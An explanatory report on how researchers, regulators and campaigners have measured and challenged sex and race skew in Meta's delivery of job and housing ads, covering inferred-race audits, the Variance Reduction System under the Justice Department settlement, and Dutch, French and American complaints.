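Only a handful of American states publish voters' race, so auditors elsewhere would have to estimate it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) examined the effects of doing so in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. They used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Meta uses to estimate users' race from surname and postcode, and followed Meta in assigning a race whenever the estimated probability passed 50%. They tested the method on 100,000 North Carolina voters, whose stated race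 they could check. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to another group. Of those it labelled White, 14% were Black.

Such errors make skew look smaller. Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 8% of Black users and 12% of White users, and a comparison ad to 10% of both. If an auditor knows everyone's race and has a list split equally between Black and White users, the job ad's audience is 40% Black and the comparison ad's is 50%, a skew of 10 points. If the auditor instead builds the list with the error rates above, half of the people on its "Black" side are not Black and see the job ad at the White rate (counting the few people of other races as White). The job ad's audience then appears to be 46.7% Black, so the measured skew is only 3.3 points.

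Imana and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm responds to people's actual race, errors in guessing race shrink a real skew and do not create a false one on average. Small audits are the most likely to miss a real skew. In simulations with a list of 10,000 people, the ordinary test missed skews in which Black users saw the ad between 8% and 26% less often than they should have.

With their correction, the auditor uses the known error rates to solve for the delivery rate and skew that would produce the reported counts, then estimates how many Black and White users actually saw each ad. In the simulations, this recovered the skews that the ordinary test had missed.

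The correction undoes the errors by enlarging the measured gap, but this also enlarges any part of the gap that came from chance. An auditor who puts the corrected counts into the same Z-test, as the researchers do, could therefore find skew where there is none. The researchers acknowledge that the correction uses only the expected error and ignores its variation, and that nobody has tried it on real ads. Raising the probability threshold is safer. At 70%, the share of White people among those labelled Black fell from 47% to 38%, but the list also gets shorter because it leaves out more people whose race is hard to infer from their names and addresses.

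### Other platforms and countries

Most of this evidence concerns Facebook in the United States, but Lambrecht and Tucker also ran their careers ad on other services there. Women received 44% of the impressions on Twitter, 14% on Instagram and 36% on Google's display network, where the sex of 13% of viewers was unknown. On Instagram, a click from a woman cost $1.74 and one from a man $0.95, but men clicked more often. Because these were single ads, the results cannot separate the effect of price from that of the platforms' predictions.

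According to Imana and colleagues, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch repeated the Facebook experiments with European audiences in 2020 and also tested Google's delivery of job ads. The campaign group Global Witness has run job ads in several countries and used the results to support complaints to equality bodies. Paired ads have also been used to test Meta's Variance Reduction System.

On job boards, researchers can compare matched user profiles instead of matched ads. For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created matching male and female profiles on China's four largest boards and compared the vacancies that the boards recommended to them. Jobs recommended to the female profiles paid 0.2% less, asked for 0.9% less experience and used slightly more stereotypically feminine language. These effects are small, and they concern recommendations rather than paid ads.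 The design shows what an individual woman would see, but it requires fictitious users, which most advertising platforms forbid.

### What a paired audit leaves out

Pairing removes the effects of price and of who is online, but those effects can also keep job ads from reaching women. If shops outbid every employer for women aged 25 to 44, two driving ads will miss those women equally, and the audit will find no skew. This is reasonable for testing whether the platform's model treats two ads differently, but less satisfactory for a woman who saw neither ad, or for a regulator who thinks platforms should not let retailers' bids determine who sees job ads.

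The audience is also limited to registered voters in one state whose details match an account on the platform. If the platform matches a larger share of White voters than of Black voters, a balanced list produces an unbalanced audience. The auditor can still compare the two ads, because both target the same audience, but cannot say what racial mix would have been fair for either one.

The voters have not consented to this use of their records. American researchers rely on the files being public, and the platform gives them only totals, never the names of people who saw an ad. In the EU, data protection law may treat an inferred race as personal data that requires consent, as Imana and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor there would find it hard to use the North Carolina method to test for differences by race, although Facebook's own breakdown still allows tests by sex and age.

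Money and time limit the number of jobs that anyone can test. The 2021 audit cost nearly $5,000 in ads and took several months of data collection and method design. It covered three kinds of job, compared with 11 in the 2019 study. Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms could offer auditors a discount, but a company that can identify auditors can also treat their ads differently. Even without a discount, a platform could without much difficulty spot an account that uploads a voter list and then runs two small, bland ads for other companies' vacancies. Nothing in these studies suggests that Facebook or LinkedIn identified auditors and treated their ads differently.

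The transparent pictures showed that Facebook's software reads images, and the paired employers showed that qualifications don't fully explain how it delivers ads. Neither experiment can show whether the model uses a person's sex directly, infers it from browsing, or has learned from the people who already follow Domino's and Instacart. Under EU law, the answer could decide whether the discrimination is direct, and so harder to justify, or indirect. Distinguishing these explanations would require the estimated action rates, which Meta does not give to advertisers.

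## Monitoring Meta's delivery system under a court settlement

A settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta covered far more ads than the few that auditors buy for paired tests. From January 2023, Meta had to show housing ads in the United States to audiences that roughly matched the ones advertisers had targeted, and to report the results every four months. Meta made this correction with its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it later chose to apply to job ads as well, although the settlement did not cover them.

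### The lawsuit and the settlement

The US housing department charged Facebook in March 2019 with breaking the Fair Housing Act. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case passed to the Justice Department, which sued and settled on the same day in June 2022. According to its press release from that day, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the Justice Department objected to Meta's targeting options, its lookalike tool, and delivery algorithms that it said relied partly on race, national origin and sex. It alleged intentional discrimination as well as unequal effects.

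Meta denied wrongdoing, and the court made no finding against it. The company paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act but a trivial sum for Meta. The department's main leverage was the threat of a trial. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the two sides had until December 2022 to agree on how much a new system would have to reduce skew. Otherwise, the settlement would have lapsed and the lawsuit could have gone ahead. After a short extension, they reached an agreement in January 2023 that set the settlement to end on June 27, 2026.

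The settlement defines a housing ad as one that offers a home to rent or buy, or a related service such as a mortgage or home insurance. Meta itself decided to extend VRS to job ads. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) announced for Meta in October 2023 that VRS now applied to job and credit ads in the United States, and would apply to housing and job ads in Canada within days. He set no targets and named no outside reviewer for job ads. He also did not mention extending VRS to Europe, so the driving ad in Italy that reached an audience of 75% men may have had no correction.

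### How VRS measures skew

VRS compares two ratios for each group. The eligible ratio describes the people who could have seen the ad, and the delivery ratio describes its actual impressions. For women, they are

Eligible ratio = impressions of all ads received by eligible women ÷ impressions of all ads received by everyone eligible

Delivery ratio = impressions of this ad received by women ÷ all impressions of this ad

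The eligible ratio counts ads from every advertiser over the previous thirty days, which gives more weight to heavy users. Suppose a job ad's eligible audience contains 1,000 men who each saw 300 ads that month and 1,000 women who each saw 200. Men received 60% of the impressions, so VRS would treat a 60% male audience as balanced.

With this baseline, VRS also picks up the effect of shops outbidding employers to reach women, which a paired-ad audit misses. The shops' ads still count towards women's eligible ratio, while women's delivery ratio for a driving job ad falls. VRS therefore measures the whole gap, whether it comes from Meta's predictions or from rival bids.

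The size of the gap is called the variance, which has a different meaning here from the one in statistics. For sex, it is

Variance = ½ × ( |eligible men − delivered men| + |eligible women − delivered women| )

If men receive 0.4 of an ad's impressions and women 0.6, and the eligible ratio for each is 0.5, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the baseline. The formula for race also adds up the gaps, for four groups (White, African American, Hispanic and other), and halves the total.

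Meta takes a user's sex from their profile and leaves out people who state neither male nor female. It has no record of users' race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode, the method that mislabelled many North Carolina voters in the test described earlier. An ad that looks balanced by estimated race may therefore be less balanced by actual race.

Meta also adds random noise to the counts of impressions by estimated race. This technique, called differential privacy, is meant to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race from the totals. Imana and colleagues question the need for it in their 2025 evaluation of the settlement, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate with a public method.

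VRS does not capture some kinds of discrimination at all. It does not measure age, although employers' exclusion of older workers first drew attention to job ads on Facebook. It also checks sex and race separately, so it misses discrimination against groups defined by both, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the 2025 evaluation. Suppose an eligible audience is split equally between Black women, White women, Black men and White men, and Meta shows the ad only to White women and Black men. Half of the viewers are women and half are Black, so both variances are zero, but no Black woman has seen the ad.

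For job ads, the most serious omission is probably targeting, because the eligible audience includes only people who match the employer's targeting choices. If a haulage firm uploads a list of current drivers that is 90% male, and the men and women on it are equally active, the eligible ratio for men is 0.9. If Meta then showed the ad to an audience that was 80% male, the formula would give a variance of 0.1, and VRS would try to show the ad to more men.

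### How VRS changes the bids

Once enough people have seen an ad, VRS measures the variance and starts adjusting the bids that Meta makes for the advertiser, multiplying the bid for a particular user by a number above or below one. A model uses the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user, to predict whether raising or lowering the bid will reduce the variance. The model does not receive the user's sex or race, but the embeddings of men and women presumably differ enough for this to work.

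The auction example from the start shows what the multiplier does. The job ad won two-thirds of the auctions for men and one-third of those for women because the relevance estimator estimated a 3% chance of clicking for men and 2% for women. Suppose the ad enters 300 auctions for men and 300 for women, and the eligible ratios are equal.

| | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
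| No adjustment | 200 | 100 | 0.17 |
| Women's bids multiplied by 1.5 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Men's bids multiplied by 0.67 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Both adjustments remove the skew completely. The first shows the job to 100 more women, at a higher price, since the ad now wins auctions it used to lose. The second shows it to 100 fewer men and no more women, which is levelling down. The variance formula gives the same result for both. Meta does not tell the advertiser which adjustments it made or what they cost.

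### What Guidehouse checked

The settlement sets coverage targets, which are the shares of housing ads whose variance must stay within 10% and within 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table gives them for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court were the vast majority of housing ads on Meta. The results come from the first and fifth reports by the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023, 2024).

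| Variance within | Target, early 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and Guidehouse verified compliance in the three reports between them. But a 10% limit is fairly loose. If half the eligible audience is women, an ad passes when women make up anywhere from 40% to 60% of the people who see it. Two ads could therefore both comply while differing by 20 percentage points, enough for a paired-ad audit to find a large skew.

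For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta gave Guidehouse a scrambled identification number, the ad's dates, its eligible and actual impressions by sex and estimated race, and the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and all its results matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't test the formula or the totals, since both sides used the same ones.

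Guidehouse also tested how Meta produced the totals, using invented users. For the fifth report, it created 10 million of them, with surnames, postcodes and sexes, and assigned them to 10,000 invented ads. Meta ran this data through its own software, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. Meta samples the eligible audience instead of counting everyone, and Guidehouse found the sampling consistent with random selection.

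The privacy noise makes the reported variance of any single ad unreliable. When Meta processed the same invented data 30 times for the first report, the variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse. Without it, 54.2% of the invented ads were within the 5% limit, compared with 32.9% with it. The noise therefore probably did not help Meta pass.

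The calculation also excludes some impressions, for example because Meta does not know the user's sex or postcode. Guidehouse counted every ad with a large discrepancy in its counts as a failure, and Meta still met the targets.

These checks covered how Meta measured delivery, but not whether the impressions it reported matched what users saw. Guidehouse had no data on individual users and ran no test ads. The settlement entitled Guidehouse to request more information and allowed either side to take a dispute to the court, but only for information needed to verify the coverage targets. That excluded the cost of an ad and the number of different people who saw it.

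### What the targets allow

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet all these targets without showing housing ads to more people. In their simplest example, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The impressions are evenly divided, so with equal eligible ratios the variance is zero, even though the ad has reached 100 men and only one woman. They recommend measuring reach instead.

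Another weakness is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally towards the target, whether it received 1,000 impressions or a million. The final target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit by any amount. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers ranked nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes impressions, by the number they received. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. If Meta left the largest ads uncorrected, it could meet the target while delivering most impressions as before. If it chose the exempt ads at random, only about 19% of impressions would go uncorrected.

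The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do, and it describes what the settlement permits, not what Meta did. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence in the other direction. Coverage by race in mid-2024 was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions (85.5%) than for all ads with at least 300 (83.8%). But the larger category runs from 1,001 impressions to many millions, so a group of very large, skewed ads could go unnoticed within it. The researchers recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes, and ask that the reviewer compare spending on ads that pass with spending on those that fail.

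The settlement also does not require the total number of impressions to stay the same, so Meta could legitimately use the levelling-down option in the auction example.

### The same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues then adapted the paired-ad method to test VRS. Advertisers cannot switch VRS off, but Meta appears to apply it to any ad with a housing label, so the researchers ran each ad twice, once with the label and once without. Because Meta requires the label on real housing ads, they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and a financial service. They expected the hair product ad to skew towards Black women and the golf ad towards White men.

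Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter file, with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. The two copies in each pair went to different lists so that they would not bid against each other. Testing six ads for sex and for race on three sets of lists made 36 pairs.

VRS did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. Variance by sex was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs (83%), just short of the 84.5% that the settlement requires at that limit. The sample is small and artificial, but it suggests that Meta might meet some of the targets for sex with little help from VRS.

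Meta does not publish the eligible ratios, so the researchers had to estimate them. They used the average delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS (42% Black and 58% White, for example). This is partly circular because it assumes that VRS works, but the researchers also asked Meta how many accounts matched each part of their lists. The counts gave 43% Black and 57% White, which supports the estimate.

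VRS reduced the number of people who saw the ads by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. These are nearly the same finding, because each ad had a fixed budget and reaching fewer people therefore raised the cost per person.

In four of the hair product ad's six pairs, both groups saw the ad less when VRS was on, so the audience became more balanced without either group gaining. In a fifth pair, one group lost a lot and the other did not gain by a similar amount. Six pairs of $20 ads are too few to tell how often this happens, and because the copies ran on different lists, some of the difference between them may come from chance or rival bids. The average across all 36 pairs is stronger evidence, though it too includes any other effects the housing label has on delivery.

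### Splitting the budget

Balanced delivery may not have to reduce reach. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget equally between four campaigns, one each for Black women, White women, Black men and White men, and compared their combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS. In 36 such comparisons, the split campaigns usually reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

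Budget splitting is also easier to explain than a model that adjusts bids, because an employer could see that a quarter of the money went to each group. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, since one group may be more expensive to reach. The researchers present the idea only as an alternative worth exploring. A real system would also need more than four groups, and small employers' budgets would not divide well.

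Employers could not use the method themselves, because Meta does not let them target job ads by sex. Meta could do it on their behalf, since it already divides budgets automatically for other purposes. But it might hesitate, because the Justice Department treated classifying users by protected traits as intentional discrimination in its complaint, and openly dividing a budget by race and sex involves such classification, even if the purpose is fairer delivery. VRS avoids giving its bidding model anyone's race or sex, which may partly explain its complicated design.

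### VRS on job ads

Only one part of the 2025 evaluation concerns the system Meta applies to job ads. The researchers reran the hair product ad on three audiences, this time labelling it as a job ad and as a credit ad, and compared the results with the earlier ones.

| Label on the hair product ad | Black share of the audience | Estimated variance by race |
|---|---|---|
| Housing (VRS required) | 43–44% | 1–2% |
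| Employment or credit (VRS voluntary) | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% | 18–23% |

The variances are measured against an eligible audience estimated to be 42% Black. With the employment label, the ad remained well outside the 10% limit for housing ads, and its audience was closer to the one it had with no correction. Either Meta applies VRS more weakly to job ads, or it accepts more variance before acting, or one day was too short for the system to work. The housing version also ran for only one day, so the last explanation is less likely unless VRS starts later on job ads.

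This is the best available evidence on job ads, but it is limited. It comes from one ad shown to three audiences, and it covers race but not sex. The ad was for a hair product labelled as employment, which Meta's systems may treat differently from a real job ad. A real job ad might also start out with less skew, leaving less to correct. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that Guidehouse's figures for housing ads also apply to job ads. Meta was not required to make the extension, which Austin described as "another important step" towards fairness. But without published targets for job ads, nobody outside the company can judge whether Meta is meeting its own standard.

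A job ad's picture would still affect who applies even if impressions were perfectly balanced. The variance formula and the data that Guidehouse receives would not capture this effect because they cover nothing after the ad appears on a screen.

Imana and colleagues also ask whether platforms should choose high-stakes ads by predicted relevance at all. Platforms could let users turn off these predictions for jobs, housing and credit while keeping them for shoes and films. That would remove the skew caused by the predictions, but not the skew caused by rival bids or the employer's own list.

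### After June 2026

The settlement's term has presumably ended on schedule, as there is no sign of an extension. Changing the settlement would have required the parties to go back to the court, and in November 2025 the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed no filing since January 2023.

Public reporting stopped well before the settlement's term ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. Five more four-month periods were due to end before the term expired. Guidehouse may have reviewed them without the results appearing on the page, which the department last updated in January 2025. The settlement's verification rules require Guidehouse to send its findings to Meta and the department but include nothing about publication. Meta wrote in December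 2023 that it would post the reports on its own site "on an ongoing basis", but by July 2026 it had added nothing there since.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS. In June 2025, Ebadolahi described it as applying to any ad labelled as housing, employment or credit. If the settlement has ended, so have the outside review and Meta's duty under the settlement to use VRS on housing ads. Meta never had such a duty for job ads, and it could weaken or switch off the system without telling employers, who receive no information about it.

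Outsiders could check by repeating the 2025 test, which would cost $1,440 for 36 pairs of ads at the same budgets. The results would show whether an employment label still changes who sees an ad. They would not show why, because VRS and the relevance estimator would remain hidden. For future reviews, Imana and colleagues recommend letting reviewers run test ads and giving them privacy-protected access to the predictions that decide the auctions.

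## Complaints to equality bodies and the burden of proof

Meta has not announced VRS for job ads in Europe, where campaigners have used discrimination law instead. They ran test ads on Facebook and took the results to equality bodies, the public agencies that handle discrimination complaints in EU countries. In 2025 the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France concluded that Facebook discriminates by sex when it decides who sees a job ad. A group of women truckers in the United States made a similar complaint in 2022, with no public result so far.

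### Who has to prove what

The person who brings a civil case normally has to prove it. A woman who was never shown an ad for a driving job could hardly do that, because only Meta has the bids and predictions that kept the ad from her. EU law therefore divides the burden of proof between the two sides. Luetz (2026), in training slides on EU gender equality law, highlights three articles of Directive 2006/54/EC: Article 2 on definitions, Article 14 on the ban on discrimination, and Article 19 on the burden of proof. Under Article 19, the complainant has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side then has to prove there was none.

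Suppose an ad for drivers was open to every adult in Italy, and 95% of the people who saw it were men. A court or equality body could presume discrimination from those figures. The platform could answer that the figures are wrong or that something unrelated to sex caused the gap. If the alleged discrimination is indirect, it could also argue that its method is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. If the platform offers no evidence, it loses, even if nobody outside the company learns how the algorithm works.

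The EU's Court of Justice developed this approach in cases about secretive employers. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men under a pay system that nobody outside management could follow, and the court held that the employer had to prove the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant asked whether the company had hired someone else. The court held that she had no right to the information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

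A complaint gives the platform a reason to explain itself, because it may lose the case if it stays silent, but it does not give anyone a right to see the algorithm. The complainant also needs less evidence than an academic auditor, and can present the skew and leave the platform to separate its causes.

### Global Witness's test ads

The facts in the European complaints came from Global Witness, a British campaign group. It bought Facebook ads for real vacancies, with neutral wording and pictures, and did not select an audience by sex. It started in the United Kingdom, where it complained to the equality and data protection regulators.

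Global Witness later reported results from six countries: the UK, the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa. For the Dutch test, it ran nine ads that linked to vacancies on Indeed and asked Facebook to show them to residents aged 18 or older, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. The law firm Parker Waichman says the French and Dutch ads ran over two-day periods and that Global Witness told Facebook to maximize clicks on the link.

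The Dutch figures below come from *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, and from the news site Ekklesia, which also gives the combined results.

| Where | Shown mostly to men | Shown mostly to women |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mechanic 96%, pilot 75% | Nursery nurse 95%, psychologist 77% |
| Netherlands | Mechanic 96%, chef 79% | Receptionist 97% |
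| All six countries | Mechanic 90.9% | Preschool teacher 78.6% |

In France, men seem to have made up only 12% of the audience for the psychologist ad.

These tests were cruder than the academic audits. The ads seem to have run on different dates, so the price of reaching women may have varied between them. But if women were more expensive to reach, every ad should have leaned towards men, and the Dutch receptionist ad was shown almost entirely to women. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 93-percentage-point gap between the Dutch mechanic and receptionist ads would give a Z-score of about 13 even if each ad had reached only 100 people.

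The tests don't rule out that women were less interested in the mechanic's job or less likely to be qualified for it. Global Witness also asked Meta to aim for clicks, so Meta could say that it did what the advertiser wanted. Imana and colleagues paired ads for similar jobs to address such objections. In a complaint under EU rules, Meta would have to prove these objections itself.

### The Dutch ruling

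Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in 2023. No individual woman had to show that she had missed a job, which suits cases where victims cannot see the harm. On 18 February 2025, in Opinion 2025-17, the Institute ruled that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users.

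Anadolu Ajansı reports that Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The Institute decided the case anyway, under the General Equal Treatment Act and other Dutch equality law. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* explains the Institute's reasoning that showing job ads on Facebook is a "service" under Dutch law, so the provider must not discriminate by sex. This applies whether or not Meta is an employer or a recruitment agency, a question that is much more difficult in the United States.

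The Institute accepted that Global Witness's research created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. Meta acknowledged that data on sex can be part of the algorithm but did not refute that using it could reinforce stereotypes, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The algorithm learns from clicks, so patterns among past users can determine what later users see. The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far this happens and to take measures against it, and that Meta had not shown that it did either.

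That duty may matter more than the finding itself. A platform that has never measured its skew cannot use ignorance as a defence, because it has no evidence to rebut the presumption. Monitoring would not be expensive for Meta, which already publishes the reach of every EU ad by age and sex. Meta would also find it hard to argue that no countermeasure exists, because it has told American employers that VRS is one.

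The complaint revealed little beyond Meta's list of the data its algorithm uses, which includes sex and age. Meta does not appear to have disclosed how much weight each type of data carries or any predicted click rates. According to Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, Meta said nothing about religion, race or ethnic origin. She suspects that these also play a part, but the test ads could only show differences by sex and age.

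The complainants had asked for a finding on age but did not get one, although Bannor said their research had found that some age groups saw the ads more than others. This may be partly because the General Equal Treatment Act does not cover age, and the separate Dutch act that does is limited to work. Treating job ads as a service therefore helps a complaint about sex more than one about age.

The Institute's decision to call the discrimination indirect is also a little surprising, since a model that takes a person's sex as an input is not obviously neutral. This classification favoured Meta, because direct discrimination is much harder to justify, but Meta still lost.

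The Institute's opinions are not legally binding and it cannot fine anyone, so *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, an article in the trade publication HRD, overstates the ruling by calling it an order. To force Meta to change the algorithm, the complainants would have to go to court, where the opinion would be useful evidence but would not settle the case.

### The French decision

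Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the French complaint to the Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), France's independent equality body. On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination based on sex. The translation is from HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

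Different treatment because of sex is close to the textbook definition of direct discrimination, so the French wording raises the same puzzle as the Dutch. Neither body seems to have wanted to equate Meta's use of sex with an employer's selection of "men".

The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make adjustments within three months to prevent bias, with a deadline in January 2026. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* quotes a Meta spokesperson saying the company disagreed with the finding and was "assessing its options". Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) dates the rejection to 4 November, less than a month into the three-month period.

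The decision is a recommendation, so Meta could reject it. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can issue a formal injunction, and if the company ignores that, the Défenseur can publish a special report naming it. The Défenseur cannot impose fines. A victim could use the decision in a French court, and the Défenseur can submit observations there.

### After the two decisions

There is no sign that Meta has changed how it delivers job ads in either country. Bannor reviewed the Dutch case for Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026, twenty months after the ruling, and reported no change by Meta. She called the case a precedent and said it was the first time a big technology company in Europe had to answer under a country's equal treatment law. No court in the Netherlands or France appears to have ruled on the algorithm since.

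Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* records that the groups had also complained to the data protection authorities in both countries, making four complaints in all. Those authorities have more power, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets them order a company to stop processing data in a certain way and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The Dutch Institute pointed out that the regulation also requires data processing to be fair and non-discriminatory. But Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish authority would normally lead a case about the whole service. Neither these authorities nor the two British regulators appear to have published a decision on the complaints.

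Two EU directives from 2024 now require member states to give equality bodies powers to investigate and to take part in court cases. Member states had to put the directives into national law by June 2026, but each can still choose whether the bodies' findings are binding. A third complaint might therefore produce more evidence from Meta than the first two did, but it could end in the same kind of recommendation.

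### The truckers' charge

The American complaint came from Real Women in Trucking, a non-profit organisation for women who drive lorries. In December 2022 it filed a charge with the EEOC. A charge is the formal complaint that must come before a discrimination lawsuit under federal employment law. This one included delivery figures for real employers' ads, which Global Witness lacked.

Meta's ad library showed the age and sex of the audiences for some American job ads because they were labelled "issues, elections or politics", on purpose or by mistake. The group's lawyers reviewed these ads and found more than 75 from 2020 to 2022 that were open to adults of every age and sex but reached skewed audiences (Real Women in Trucking, 2022). Some of the widest gaps are below.

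| Job advertised | Smaller sex's share of the audience | Share aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, North Carolina | 5% women | 11% |
| Fleet mechanic, Chicago | Under 1% women | 9% |
| Heating and air-conditioning technician | 3% women | 2% |
| Firefighter, entry level | 14% women | 10% |
| Administrative assistant at a school | 2% men | 6% |
| Home care aide | 6% men | 1% |

For comparison, Facebook's own advertising tool put women at 54% of the American users interested in job hunting, and people aged 55 or over at more than 28%. (The truckers' law firm, in Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination against women* (2022), gave the North Carolina ad 6% women, but the age bands in the library add up to 94% men and 5% women.)

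The lawyers expected Meta to blame the employers' targeting, so they checked the interests that employers can still select for job ads. Women made up 51% of users interested in construction, 49% of those interested in landscaping and 41% of those interested in trucks. Even an employer who selected trucks could not have reached an audience that was 5% female unless the algorithm also skewed who saw the ad.

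This covers interests but not custom audiences, which the charge does not discuss. Uploaded lists of current staff could explain some of the 75 ads but are unlikely to explain all of them, since the employers were unrelated. The ads also do not show how common such skew is, because the lawyers chose them as examples from a group that Meta had labelled political. The lawyers noted that Meta holds the same figures for every job ad and could easily give them to the EEOC.

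They also found three job ads from September 2022 whose audiences had an upper age limit, which Facebook had promised in 2019 to block. One, for engineers at Portland's transport department, was shown only to people aged 25 to 54. Meta took it down for breaking its policies, but only after showing it at least 30,000 times. The other two did not carry the employment label, so Meta's software had apparently failed to recognise them as job ads even though they contained words such as "hiring".

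The lawyers also had to fit Meta into one of the categories that Title VII covers. They mainly argue that Facebook is an employment agency because it regularly finds workers for employers. Facebook had answered an earlier lawsuit by comparing itself to a newspaper that prints classified ads. In reply, the lawyers cite *Morrow*, a 1972 case in which a federal court in Mississippi held that a newspaper could count as an employment agency if it actively sorted its job ads into "male" and "female" columns. They argue that Facebook does more than that newspaper did because it picks the individual people who see each job. The argument seems strong, but no court has tested it on ad delivery.

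Meta replied that it was reviewing the complaint and that fairness in ads was "an industry-wide challenge", according to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads*. At the time, Meta was still testing VRS.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC was investigating in December 2023, when lawyers from the AARP Foundation (2023), the charitable arm of a large American organisation for older people, joined the case. Nobody appears to have announced an outcome since. Title VII forbids the EEOC to publish charges, so the case could have ended without public notice.

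US federal policy now disfavors charges of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the intention. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. On 15 September the EEOC told its offices to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of the month (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*). A former Amazon delivery driver whose case had been under investigation sued to stop this. A federal judge dismissed her suit in November for lack of standing (HR Dive, 2025), which left the policy in place.

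The truckers' charge mainly alleges intentional discrimination, on the ground that the algorithm uses sex and age directly. The lawyers cite a Facebook help page that listed "your age, your gender" among the things Facebook could use to decide which ads to show. Meta's statement at the Dutch hearing also supports this allegation. The 2025 instruction would not require the EEOC to drop the intentional discrimination claim, but it would affect the disparate impact claim that neutral data, such as the groups a user has joined, also disadvantage women.

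The truckers can also sue without the EEOC. The legal news service Mondaq notes that disparate impact remains unlawful and that anyone who receives a "right to sue" letter from the agency can still go to court. Fortune (2026), reporting on a lawsuit by Meta workers over layoffs, adds that several states explicitly ban disparate impact. However, a private plaintiff would have to pay for the case and would get delivery data from Meta only if the case got far enough for the court to order it.

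Claims about age face a further obstacle because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reported that the AARP Foundation asked a judge to reject a similar argument by the software company Workday in a case about its AI screening tools. Someone who never saw the ad is in an even weaker position than someone who applied.

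### Section 230

A platform can also try to end a lawsuit early by invoking Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what others publish and has no exception for civil rights law. The truckers' lawyers did not address Section 230 in their charge, but a court would have to.

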